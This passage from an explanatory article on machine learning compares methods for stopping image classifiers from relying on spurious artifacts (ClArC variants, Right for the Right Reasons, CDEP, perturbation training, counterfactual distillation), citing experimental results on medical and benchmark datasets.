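P-ClArC changes the activations of every image, including those without the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues give two reasons why this can suppress valid features too. First, a feature can be an artifact for one class and valid for another. For example, a network should not recognise horses by the striped hurdles around them, but it needs stripes to tell zebras from horses. Second, the CAV may overlap with valid features, as in the misaligned example above.

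They found such overlap in both datasets they examined. In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC 2019, they computed a CAV for bright reflections on the skin. Clean images varied widely along this direction, which contradicts the assumptions behind P-ClArC. Images with pale skin or white patches had especially high values. White patches may matter for a diagnosis, so setting the values along this direction to an average can remove useful information.

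In a test with ten classes of artificial birds, half of the training images of one class contained between one and ten background objects that never appeared with the other classes. Projecting out all ten objects reduced accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6% for ResNet-18, from 91.8% to 4.6% for VGG-16, and from 86.6% to 10.7% for EfficientNet-B0. Random guessing would give 10%. In EfficientNet-B0, one object's CAV had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average feature direction of a class that never appeared with that object.

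To remove several artifacts at once, Bareeva and colleagues put their CAVs into the columns of a matrix $V$ and generalise the formula:

$$h(x) = x - V(V^T V)^{-1}V^T (x - z).$$

The middle factor accounts for overlap between the CAVs, so the formula doesn't subtract a shared component twice. Each additional CAV still removes another dimension from the activations, and VGG-16's accuracy on clean bird images fell as the number of suppressed objects grew.

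### Correcting only some images

The remedy that Bareeva and colleagues propose is Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), which applies the projection only when an image meets a chosen condition. The network first processes the image as usual. A rule then decides which artifacts, if any, to suppress, and the layers after the projection run again with only those CAVs removed. The researchers tested three rules:

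- **Class condition:** suppress an artifact only if the network predicts a class associated with it. For hurdles, this would correct predictions of "horse" and leave predictions of "zebra" alone.
- **Artifact condition:** suppress an artifact only if a linear classifier detects it in the activations. These detectors were right on 89% to 100% of held-out images.
- **Both conditions together.**

The paper also suggests stricter conditions, such as requiring the artifact to have high relevance for the prediction, or having an expert inspect the heatmap and decide.

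For ISIC 2019, the researchers suppressed band-aids, skin markers and reflections. The first three rows give accuracy in percent on clean test images. The last three give accuracy after they superimposed a reflection on every test image.

| Test images and network | Original | Always project | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
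| Clean, VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Clean, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| Reflection, ResNet-18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| Reflection, VGG-16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Reflection, EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

Combining both conditions kept accuracy on clean images within about a point of the original. On images with reflections, the class condition was the most reliable, raising accuracy by 8 to 28 points over the original networks. Requiring the artifact detector to fire removed most of these gains on ResNet-18 and VGG-16. On VGG-16, always projecting worked best. It reduced the share of relevance on the reflections from 46% to 21%, while combining both conditions reduced it only to 39%. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such cases to conditions that failed to trigger when they should have.

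High accuracy on clean images can therefore mean that the correction rarely acts. This happened with a two-class bird dataset in which the researchers had created a backdoor by putting a green box into a third of the images of one class and labelling them as the other. The networks then misclassified most birds with a box. On ResNet-18, always projecting raised accuracy on these birds from 12% to 100% but lowered accuracy on clean birds from 99% to 40%. With the artifact condition, accuracy was 97% on birds with the box and 98% on clean birds. On VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, no version of the projection removed the backdoor. Using both conditions preserved accuracy on clean birds, but accuracy on birds with the box stayed at 27% and 6%, the same as before the correction.

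Conditions also don't protect valid features in the images that the method corrects. In the ten-class dataset, EfficientNet-B0 originally recognised 97% of the birds that appeared with the background objects, but only 1.5% after correction with both conditions applied. The network's heavy reliance on the objects may explain part of this loss, but these birds also had their normal distinguishing parts, and the corrected network could no longer use those parts.

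### Medical images and recordings

Medical data is a natural application because equipment and clinical routines leave many artifacts. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, combine finding, describing and correcting artifacts in one procedure called Reveal2Revise. They apply it to four datasets, using both real artifacts and ones they inserted themselves:

| Data | Real artifacts | Inserted artifact |
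|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | Band-aids, rulers, skin markers | Black circle, as from a microscope |
| Pictures of the digestive tract (HyperKvasir) | Insertion tubes, mostly in healthy cases | Timestamp |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Pacemakers, more common with enlarged hearts | Increased brightness |
| Heart recordings (PTB-XL) | None tested | Static noise in one channel |

A CAV can be more useful than an image mask for an artifact such as brightness, which affects every pixel and so leaves no region to cover. The CAV needs only a yes-or-no label for each image. Whether to treat a pacemaker as an artifact is harder to judge. A pacemaker has a medical meaning and accompanies heart disease, but it does not cause the enlarged heart that the network should detect.

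Pahde and colleagues also use the CAV to reduce labelling work. They start with a few images known to contain the artifact, fit a CAV and compute a score $v^T a(x)$ for every other image, where $a(x)$ is the image's activation. A person checks the images with the highest scores and corrects their labels, and the corrected labels give a better CAV for the next round. This process found rulers and pacemakers in images whose labels did not mention them. CAVs generally found such images better than the best single neuron did, but the results depended on the layer. Pacemakers were detectable only in later layers.

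The researchers report reducing the influence of the artifacts in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and vision transformer models. They warn of collateral damage in this setting too. For example, a network may represent the colours that indicate melanoma together with natural variation in skin tone, so suppressing one could impair its use of the other.

Newer methods still target a known artifact but change how the network learns to ignore it. One variant, RR-ClArC, penalises the network's sensitivity to the CAV during fine-tuning. Delzer and Bender say it generally works better than both original versions. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) is closer to A-ClArC, since it also adds altered images to the training data. Its method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, generates images tailored to the current network's shortcuts and uses them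 to both find and correct those shortcuts, so it needs neither heatmaps nor a CAV.

Pahde and colleagues also turn CAVs back into masks, using LRP to find which pixels produce a high score along the artifact's direction. The best layer for this varied by artifact, and for the microscope artifact the method highlighted mainly the edge of the circle. Such masks can save experts from outlining each artifact by hand for methods like RRR.

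## How does training a model to be right for the right reasons work?

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced RRR, which penalises a network during training for its sensitivity to masked features. Unlike projective ClArC, RRR adds no layer to the network.

### The loss

For images $n$, classes $k$ and input features $d$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

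The first term is cross-entropy, the usual prediction error. Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked feature $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. This term adds up the log-probabilities of all the classes, takes the gradient with respect to each marked feature, and squares it. The third term is weight decay, which pulls every weight $\theta_i$ towards zero.

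Each image has its own mask, so a person can mark a tag wherever it appears. An image without a mask adds nothing to the second term. Ross and colleagues shrank the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when an image lies far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

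The case of two classes shows why they use log-probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of the first class and $s$ is the difference between the two logits, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}.$$

When the network is nearly certain, $1-2p$ is close to 1 or −1, so the penalty acts on almost the full gradient of $s$. For the same image, the gradient of the probability itself, $p(1-p)\,\partial s/\partial x$, is close to zero. But the log version's penalty is zero at $p = 0.5$, however strongly the artifact affects the score.

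### Second derivatives and the penalty weight

Reducing the penalty during training requires its derivative with respect to the weights. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, so this is a second derivative. Take a network with one hidden unit, $f = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$. When the unit is active, the input gradient is $vw$, the penalty is $(vw)^2$, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $2v^2w$. In a deep network, computing this second derivative means differentiating through the whole backward pass. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) estimates that even the simplest gradient penalties more than double the memory that training needs.

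Validation accuracy is a poor guide for setting $\lambda_1$, because the validation images usually contain the same artifact. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. In most of their experiments, this value was 1,000. Results changed little when the two terms differed by a factor of ten, but a much larger weight made the prediction error negligible in the loss, and the network's predictions were no better than chance.

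### Experiments with known cues

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. For Decoy MNIST, they put a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a random corner of each image. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images. With the penalty applied to the squares, its test accuracy was 96%, the same as on ordinary MNIST.

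A second dataset joined measurements of iris flowers to unrelated measurements of breast tumours, so either set could predict the label. Accuracy was 92% with both sets and 81% when the researchers removed the iris features from the test data. After training with the iris features masked, removing them barely changed accuracy.

Masking every image may not be necessary. In a set of tiny coloured images, a network could predict the class equally well by checking whether the four corners matched or whether three pixels at the top all differed. Without masking, the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made it switch to the other rule. Fifty masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

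These were favourable conditions. The masks were exactly right, and each dataset had a second rule that a small network could learn easily.

### Looking for other explanations without a mask

When nobody knows which features to mask, Ross and colleagues use the network's own gradients to build the masks:

1. Train a network without the explanation penalty.
2. In each training image, mark the features whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one.
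3. Train a new network with these features masked.
4. Add the features that the new network relies on to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert then compares the networks and chooses the one with the best reasons. On the coloured pictures, the first two networks used the two valid rules, and the third had noisy explanations and low accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal test accuracy, but by the last repetition the network was using the grey squares again in some cases. On a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the important words changed from one network to the next, but test accuracy was unstable.

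The search therefore produces candidates but does not determine which of them is sound. It also depends on the data containing another good rule and on the unwanted cue having large gradients.

### Penalising contributions instead of gradients

Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with a measure of contribution in Contextual Decomposition Explanation Penalization (CDEP). For a chosen group of features $S$, such as all the pixels of a band-aid, contextual decomposition splits the logits into two parts, $\beta$ for the group's contribution and $\gamma$ for everything else. It makes this split layer by layer during the forward pass. CDEP then adds the penalty

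$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $e_{i,S}$ is the contribution that the user wants, which is zero for an artifact. Ordinary backpropagation is enough to train with this penalty. If the early layers stay frozen, training doesn't need to pass gradients through them either. The drawback is that every type of layer needs its own rule for the split. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that this can make CDEP difficult or impossible to use with networks based on attention.

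The same work introduces penalties on expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients. Rieger and colleagues included these penalties in their comparison, which used a version of Decoy MNIST and a harder dataset, ColorMNIST. In ColorMNIST, each digit had its own colour during training, and the colours were inverted in the test images. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Penalty | Decoy MNIST | ColorMNIST |
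|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 0.2 |
| RRR | 99.0 | 0.2 |
| Expected gradients | 97.8 | 10.0 |
| CDEP | 97.2 | 31.0 |

All three penalties solved the first task. On ColorMNIST the same pixels carry both the colour and the shape, so no mask can separate the two. CDEP made some progress by penalising the contribution of single pixels, which can reveal colour but not shape, without penalising that of groups of pixels. Its 31% accuracy is still far below what such a network achieves on ordinary digits. The network trained with expected gradients always gave the same answer, so its 10% accuracy is chance level.

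Rieger and colleagues detected the coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions automatically, by their unusual colour. On test images without patches, the F1 score was 0.56 without a penalty and 0.61 with CDEP. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.59, so most of the gain didn't require explanations. RRR scored only 0.46, but memory limits forced the researchers to train it in small batches and prevented a proper search for good settings. No cancerous lesion in the data had a patch, so the test could not show whether a model would call a patched cancer harmless, which is the most dangerous error.

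The target contribution can also be nonzero. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Rieger and colleagues trained a network to give more importance to race and its interactions with other features. The share of Black defendants wrongly classed as likely to reoffend fell from 47% to 39%, and the share of white defendants fell from 22% to 20%. Hiding race from the network reduced the share for Black defendants only to 44%.

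### Feedback from people

RRR requires the masks to exist before training starts. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) collects them during training, through a procedure called explanatory interactive learning. The system picks an image, predicts its label and displays an explanation. A person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts of the image that should not have influenced the prediction. Training then continues with this feedback.

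The system can use the marked parts as a mask for the RRR penalty. It can also make counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but with the marked parts randomised or replaced. Counterexamples need no gradients, so they work with any kind of model.

To test both options, Schramowski and colleagues simulated a user who always gave complete and correct feedback. They used a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

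| Feedback | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 48 |
| One counterexample per image | 93 | 82 |
| Three counterexamples per image | 92 | 85 |
| Five counterexamples per image | 92 | 85 |
| RRR penalty | 89 | 85 |

The RRR penalty can also be applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each position in that layer summarises a larger part of the image. On five classes from PASCAL VOC, this version stopped a network from relying on the copyright tag in the horse pictures. Accuracy on the normal test images, where the tag is still a helpful cue, fell from 78% to 73%.

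The main application was detecting leaf disease in sugar beet, where networks had learned to use the agar jelly under the leaf samples. On images that recorded many wavelengths of light, a network's balanced accuracy fell from 99% to 95% after correction. But when the researchers replaced the background with the average colour of the training images, the corrected network scored 82%, while the original scored 50%, the level of chance. When they used the average colour of the background alone, the corrected network scored 87% and the original 81%. The original network's score thus differed by 31 points depending on the replacement colour, so a single replacement test can greatly overstate or understate a network's dependence on an artifact.

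### Penalising a concept direction

To correct for an artifact such as increased brightness, RRR would have to mask every pixel, which makes the network less sensitive to everything. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, apply the RRR idea to a concept activation vector instead. Their method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), fine-tunes the network with the added penalty

$$L_{RR}(x) = \Big(\nabla_a\big[\,m \cdot \tilde f(a(x))\,\big] \cdot v\Big)^2 ,$$

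where $a(x)$ is the activation of one layer, $\tilde f$ stands for the later layers that turn it into class scores, and $v$ is the artifact's CAV. The penalty is zero when a small step along $v$ leaves the weighted sum of class scores unchanged. As in A-ClArC, the layers up to the CAV stay frozen.

The vector $m$ holds one number per class. To correct a single class, the user sets that class's entry to 1 and the others to 0. To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues randomly set each entry to 1 or −1 for every image. If all the entries were 1, an artifact that raised one class's score by 3 and lowered another's by 3 would add nothing to the penalty, because the two effects would cancel out.

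The method still needs an accurate CAV. In the two-unit example from the previous section, the score is $2x_1 + x_2$, the tag lies along (1, 0), and the misaligned CAV is (0.8, 0.6). With the correct CAV, the penalty is zero when the weight on the tag is zero, whatever the other weight is. With the misaligned CAV, the penalty is zero only when the two weights are a multiple of (0.6, −0.8), so unless both weights are zero, the tag and the valid evidence count in opposite directions. Consistent with this, Dreyer and colleagues got the best corrections from pattern CAVs.

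RR-ClArC was tested on four artifacts: brightened hand X-rays in a bone-age task, messages hidden in the lowest bits of skin-lesion images, timestamps on ImageNet pictures, and the shirt collars that made networks less likely to recognise blond hair in CelebA portraits. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "biased" test images all contain the artifact, and the clean images are the ordinary test set.

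| Network and data | Biased: original | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Clean: original | Clean: RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, bone age | 49.8 | 49.8 | 77.4 | 69.0 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| VGG-16, skin lesions | 34.9 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 43.5 | 49.6 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| VGG-16, CelebA | 82.8 | 91.2 | 60.8 | 90.4 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
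| EfficientNet-B0, bone age | 44.3 | 49.6 | 35.1 | 54.2 | 70.3 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin lesions | 62.9 | 68.7 | 29.6 | 72.8 | 75.6 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 53.2 | 59.1 | 54.6 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CelebA | 58.3 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 60.6 | 77.6 | 96.6 | 92.0 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on biased images in every row, apart from a tie on ImageNet with VGG-16. The same was true of ResNet-18. Its lead over RRR was largest for brightness, as expected, and only one or two points for collars, which a mask can cover. RR-ClArC sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images by four to six points, as in two EfficientNet rows and on bone age with ResNet-18, where accuracy fell from 75.1% to 71.1%.

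Penalising a deeper layer also takes less computation, because the extra backward pass stops at the CAV's layer. RR-ClArC lengthened VGG-16's training by about 20%, and RRR by 73%. Correcting a single class avoided some of the damage that ClArC does to valid features. Dreyer and colleagues taught a network to ignore timestamps when recognising a tench, a kind of fish, without losing accuracy on classes such as "digital clock". Both earlier versions of ClArC made those classes harder to recognise.

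### A small gradient does not prove independence

RRR and RR-ClArC both penalise the slope of the output at the training examples. The slope can be almost zero even if the artifact decides the prediction. Suppose that an artifact $m$ is either present, with a value of 1, or absent, with a value of −1, and that the logit is

$$f(m) = 10\tanh(5m), \qquad f'(m) = \frac{50}{\cosh^2(5m)} .$$

| $m$ | Logit | Gradient |
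|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10.0 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.009 |

The gradient of the logit with respect to the artifact is about 0.009 at both values that occur in the data, 1 (present) and −1 (absent). Yet switching the artifact from present to absent moves the logit from about 10 to about −10. The logit changes steeply only between those values, where there are no training examples. Integrated gradients would detect the dependence if the baseline were −1, because the path from −1 to 1 crosses the steep part.

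Training can even reduce the penalty by making the step steeper. If the logit changes to $10\tanh(10m)$, the gradient at 1 and −1 falls below one millionth, while the effect of switching the artifact stays the same. This can happen unintentionally, although people can also deliberately train a network to give misleading explanations.

The problem should be smaller for RR-ClArC when few layers follow the one with the CAV. If the remaining layers were exactly linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and a gradient of zero along $v$ would mean that the scores do not depend on that direction. But the artifact could still affect the scores through directions the CAV misses.

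### Training on changed inputs

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) make this objection in general form in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They argue that a gradient penalty removes a shortcut for all inputs only if the network is very smooth. Strong weight decay can make it smooth enough, but risks reducing accuracy. They prove similar results for Gaussian processes, a family of random functions with adjustable smoothness. They also trained a small network on points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate marked as irrelevant. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was vertical at every training point but curved between the points, so the vertical coordinate still affected predictions. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

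Their remedy is to change the marked features during training and require the prediction to stay correct:

$$\ell(x) + \alpha \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell(x + \epsilon \odot A) .$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction error, and multiplying $\epsilon$ by the mask $A$ ensures that only marked features change, each by at most $\kappa$. This limit must be large enough to reveal the shortcut. In the example above, a change of 0.5 from $m = 1$ lowers the logit only from 10.0 to 9.9, which is too little to affect training, but a change of 2 would be enough.

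Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. One averages over random changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a harmful change in several steps. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range guaranteed to contain each logit for every permitted change, and trains against the worst case. IBP works poorly with large networks.

All three struggle when many features are irrelevant. In a linear example, each of $D$ irrelevant features equals the label exactly, and one valid feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random changes gives the irrelevant features a combined weight of $D/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$, this is half the total weight for 10 irrelevant features and 90% for 90.

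Heo and colleagues therefore also combined the changes with the RRR penalty. They used the sugar beet leaves, the skin lesions with coloured patches, and a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half of the image and changes sides at random. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst group accuracy, in percent. The groups are the classes, except for the skin lesions, where the groups take patches into account.

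| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| RRR | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| CDEP | 14.5 / 10.0 | 67.9 / 54.2 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| Random changes | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| PGD | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| IBP | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
| PGD and RRR | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
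| IBP and RRR | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

Combining RRR with IBP worked far better on Decoy MNIST than either method alone. Judging by the gradients, this may be because RRR made the network less sensitive to the digit as well as the decoy, while IBP preserved sensitivity to the digit but didn't fully suppress the decoy. An appendix gives lower figures for RRR on this dataset, 64.1% and 28.1%, which would widen the gap. On the leaves and the skin lesions, the combined methods gained much less over PGD or IBP alone, and on the leaves PGD did slightly better without RRR.

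In the skin-lesion experiments, training with PGD and RRR together raised accuracy on harmless lesions without patches from 56% to 70%, but it also lowered accuracy on cancers from 80% to 70%. The networks also still used the patches. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in images of harmless lesions, accuracy fell from 99% to 62% after training with PGD, and from 99.6% to 82.5% after training with IBP and RRR. These figures varied widely between runs, and painting over a patch may itself confuse a network, but drops this large suggest that much of the dependence remained.

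Perturbation training also takes longer. On the skin lesions, RRR took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, IBP with RRR 3.5 times, and PGD with RRR 7 times. Like perturbation training, counterexamples such as those of Schramowski and colleagues change an artifact by a full step instead of measuring a slope. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the 2025 method from the previous section, generates counterexamples automatically.

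### Better heatmaps without better predictions

All these methods assume that a network which attends to the right region will also generalise better. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption on chest X-rays. In one task, the network had to detect enlarged hearts. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection of X-rays and 10% from another, and these shares were reversed in the test data. In the other task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the data were split in the same way by the direction from which the X-ray was taken instead of by collection.

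They compared RRR with four other ways of using a mask of the relevant region:

- **Masked training** shuffles the pixels outside the region in every training image.
- **GradMask** penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits, outside the region.
- **ActDiff** penalises the distance between the network's internal activations for the full image and for the image with its surroundings shuffled.
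- **Adversarial training** teaches the network to produce activations from which a second network cannot tell these two images apart.

The table shows the AUC on the test data (0.5 is chance) and the overlap between the mask and the pixels with the highest integrated gradients (1 is a perfect match).

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
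| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

For enlarged hearts, masked training gave the best predictions, although its heatmaps matched the mask much less closely than ActDiff's. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its heatmaps got worse. In an artificial task, where the shortcut was a small square in a corner, better heatmaps came with better predictions. Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship in the X-rays, and doubt that heatmaps can show whether a network has learned a shortcut.

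One reason may be that a mask cannot exclude a shortcut inside it. The mask for enlarged hearts was a circle that cut off the edges of the image, but X-rays from two collections can differ in contrast or sharpness throughout the image, including inside that circle. A network can also learn a pattern inside the region and then respond to the same pattern outside it, which may be why masked training left so much attribution on the shoulders.

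The poor results for RRR are less conclusive because Viviano and colleagues tried penalty weights only up to 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, although the best value depends on the network and the data. ActDiff, which compares activations instead of gradients, was more reliable when the correlation reversed, but it did harm when there was no misleading correlation to remove, lowering the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. Viviano and colleagues also tuned every method on validation data with the reversed correlation, which someone correcting a network for an unfamiliar hospital would not have.

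## How well do the corrections work when compared side by side?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own method, chose the datasets and ran the competing methods themselves. Delzer and Bender reimplemented five corrections and applied them all to the same networks. Unlike Viviano and colleagues, they tuned the methods on validation images with the same misleading correlation as the training images.

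### Nine networks with strong shortcuts

Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from scratch on each of nine datasets. Eight are the symmetric and asymmetric versions of four image collections on which they also checked SpRAy's labels. In Squares, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square regardless of the background's brightness. Smiling and Blond use the celebrity portraits, with watermark opacity and gender respectively as the misleading features. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect cancer in the tissue samples with a hospital's colour cast.

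Each of these eight datasets has 800 training and 200 validation images, with as few as 8 training and 2 validation images in a group. The ninth dataset, Follicles, is less extreme, with at least 93 training images per group. Its task is to tell growing ovarian follicles from immature ones, and size is the misleading feature.

The uncorrected networks relied heavily on these features. On symmetric Squares, ordinary validation accuracy was 97.5%, but average group accuracy on the test images was 51.1%.

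### The five corrections

- **Projective ClArC (P-ClArC)** removes the artifact's direction from the activations. In this study, the later layers were also fine-tuned.
- **Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC)** fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on a set with equally many images from each group.
- **Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO)** trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where its loss is highest.
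- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)** adds generated images that contradict the shortcut to the training data.

DFR and Group DRO use no explanations, so they serve as baselines. For group losses $L_g$ and group sizes $n_g$, the aim of Group DRO can be written as

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right).$$

The second term gives small groups more weight, because networks usually generalise worse on them. In the symmetric datasets, the term is seven times larger for a group of 8 images than for a group of 392. In practice, the algorithm updates the network on all groups at once and gradually shifts weight towards those with high losses.

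CFKD works as follows:

1. An image generator changes an image slightly, until the network assigns it to the other class.
2. A teacher, such as a human expert, decides whether the changed image really belongs to that class.
3. If it does not, the image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The network trains further on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle can be repeated.

For example, the generator might make the watermark on an unsmiling face more opaque until the network detects a smile. The teacher sees that the mouth has not changed and labels the new image "not smiling". This adds an example to one of the smallest groups without anyone having to identify the watermark as a shortcut first. CFKD can work even when those groups are empty, whereas DFR and Group DRO need images from every group. CFKD takes much more work when there are many classes, because each pair of classes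 needs its own generated images.

### Results with correct group labels

Each cell in the table gives average group accuracy followed by worst group accuracy, in percent. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels. The last row is the mean over the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Original | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
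| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
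| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
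| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six datasets and the second highest on two. Its lead over RR-ClArC nearly disappeared on worst group accuracy, where each method beat the other on four datasets and they tied on Follicles. Group DRO and P-ClArC also had almost the same mean worst group accuracy, although P-ClArC had clearly higher average group accuracy.

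On symmetric Squares, Group DRO correctly classified about half of the images in the smallest groups, but lost accuracy on the large groups. The two ClArC methods improved accuracy on the small groups without this loss. CFKD came close to classifying images by the square alone.

The usual order was reversed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where DFR had the highest average group accuracy, just ahead of P-ClArC and Group DRO. RR-ClArC and CFKD did not improve average group accuracy. RR-ClArC raised worst group accuracy from 42.1% to 54.9%, but CFKD lowered it to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause of CFKD's failure. The generated images looked plausible, but judging whether a changed tissue sample shows cancer takes specialist knowledge.

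### Why the baselines did poorly

On eight of the datasets, DFR had only 32 images to learn from, eight from each group. These images came from the training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so DFR had almost no error to correct. DFR's inventors recommend using images that the network has not seen. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images and raised average group accuracy by ten points. The network initially classified 81.6% of those images correctly.

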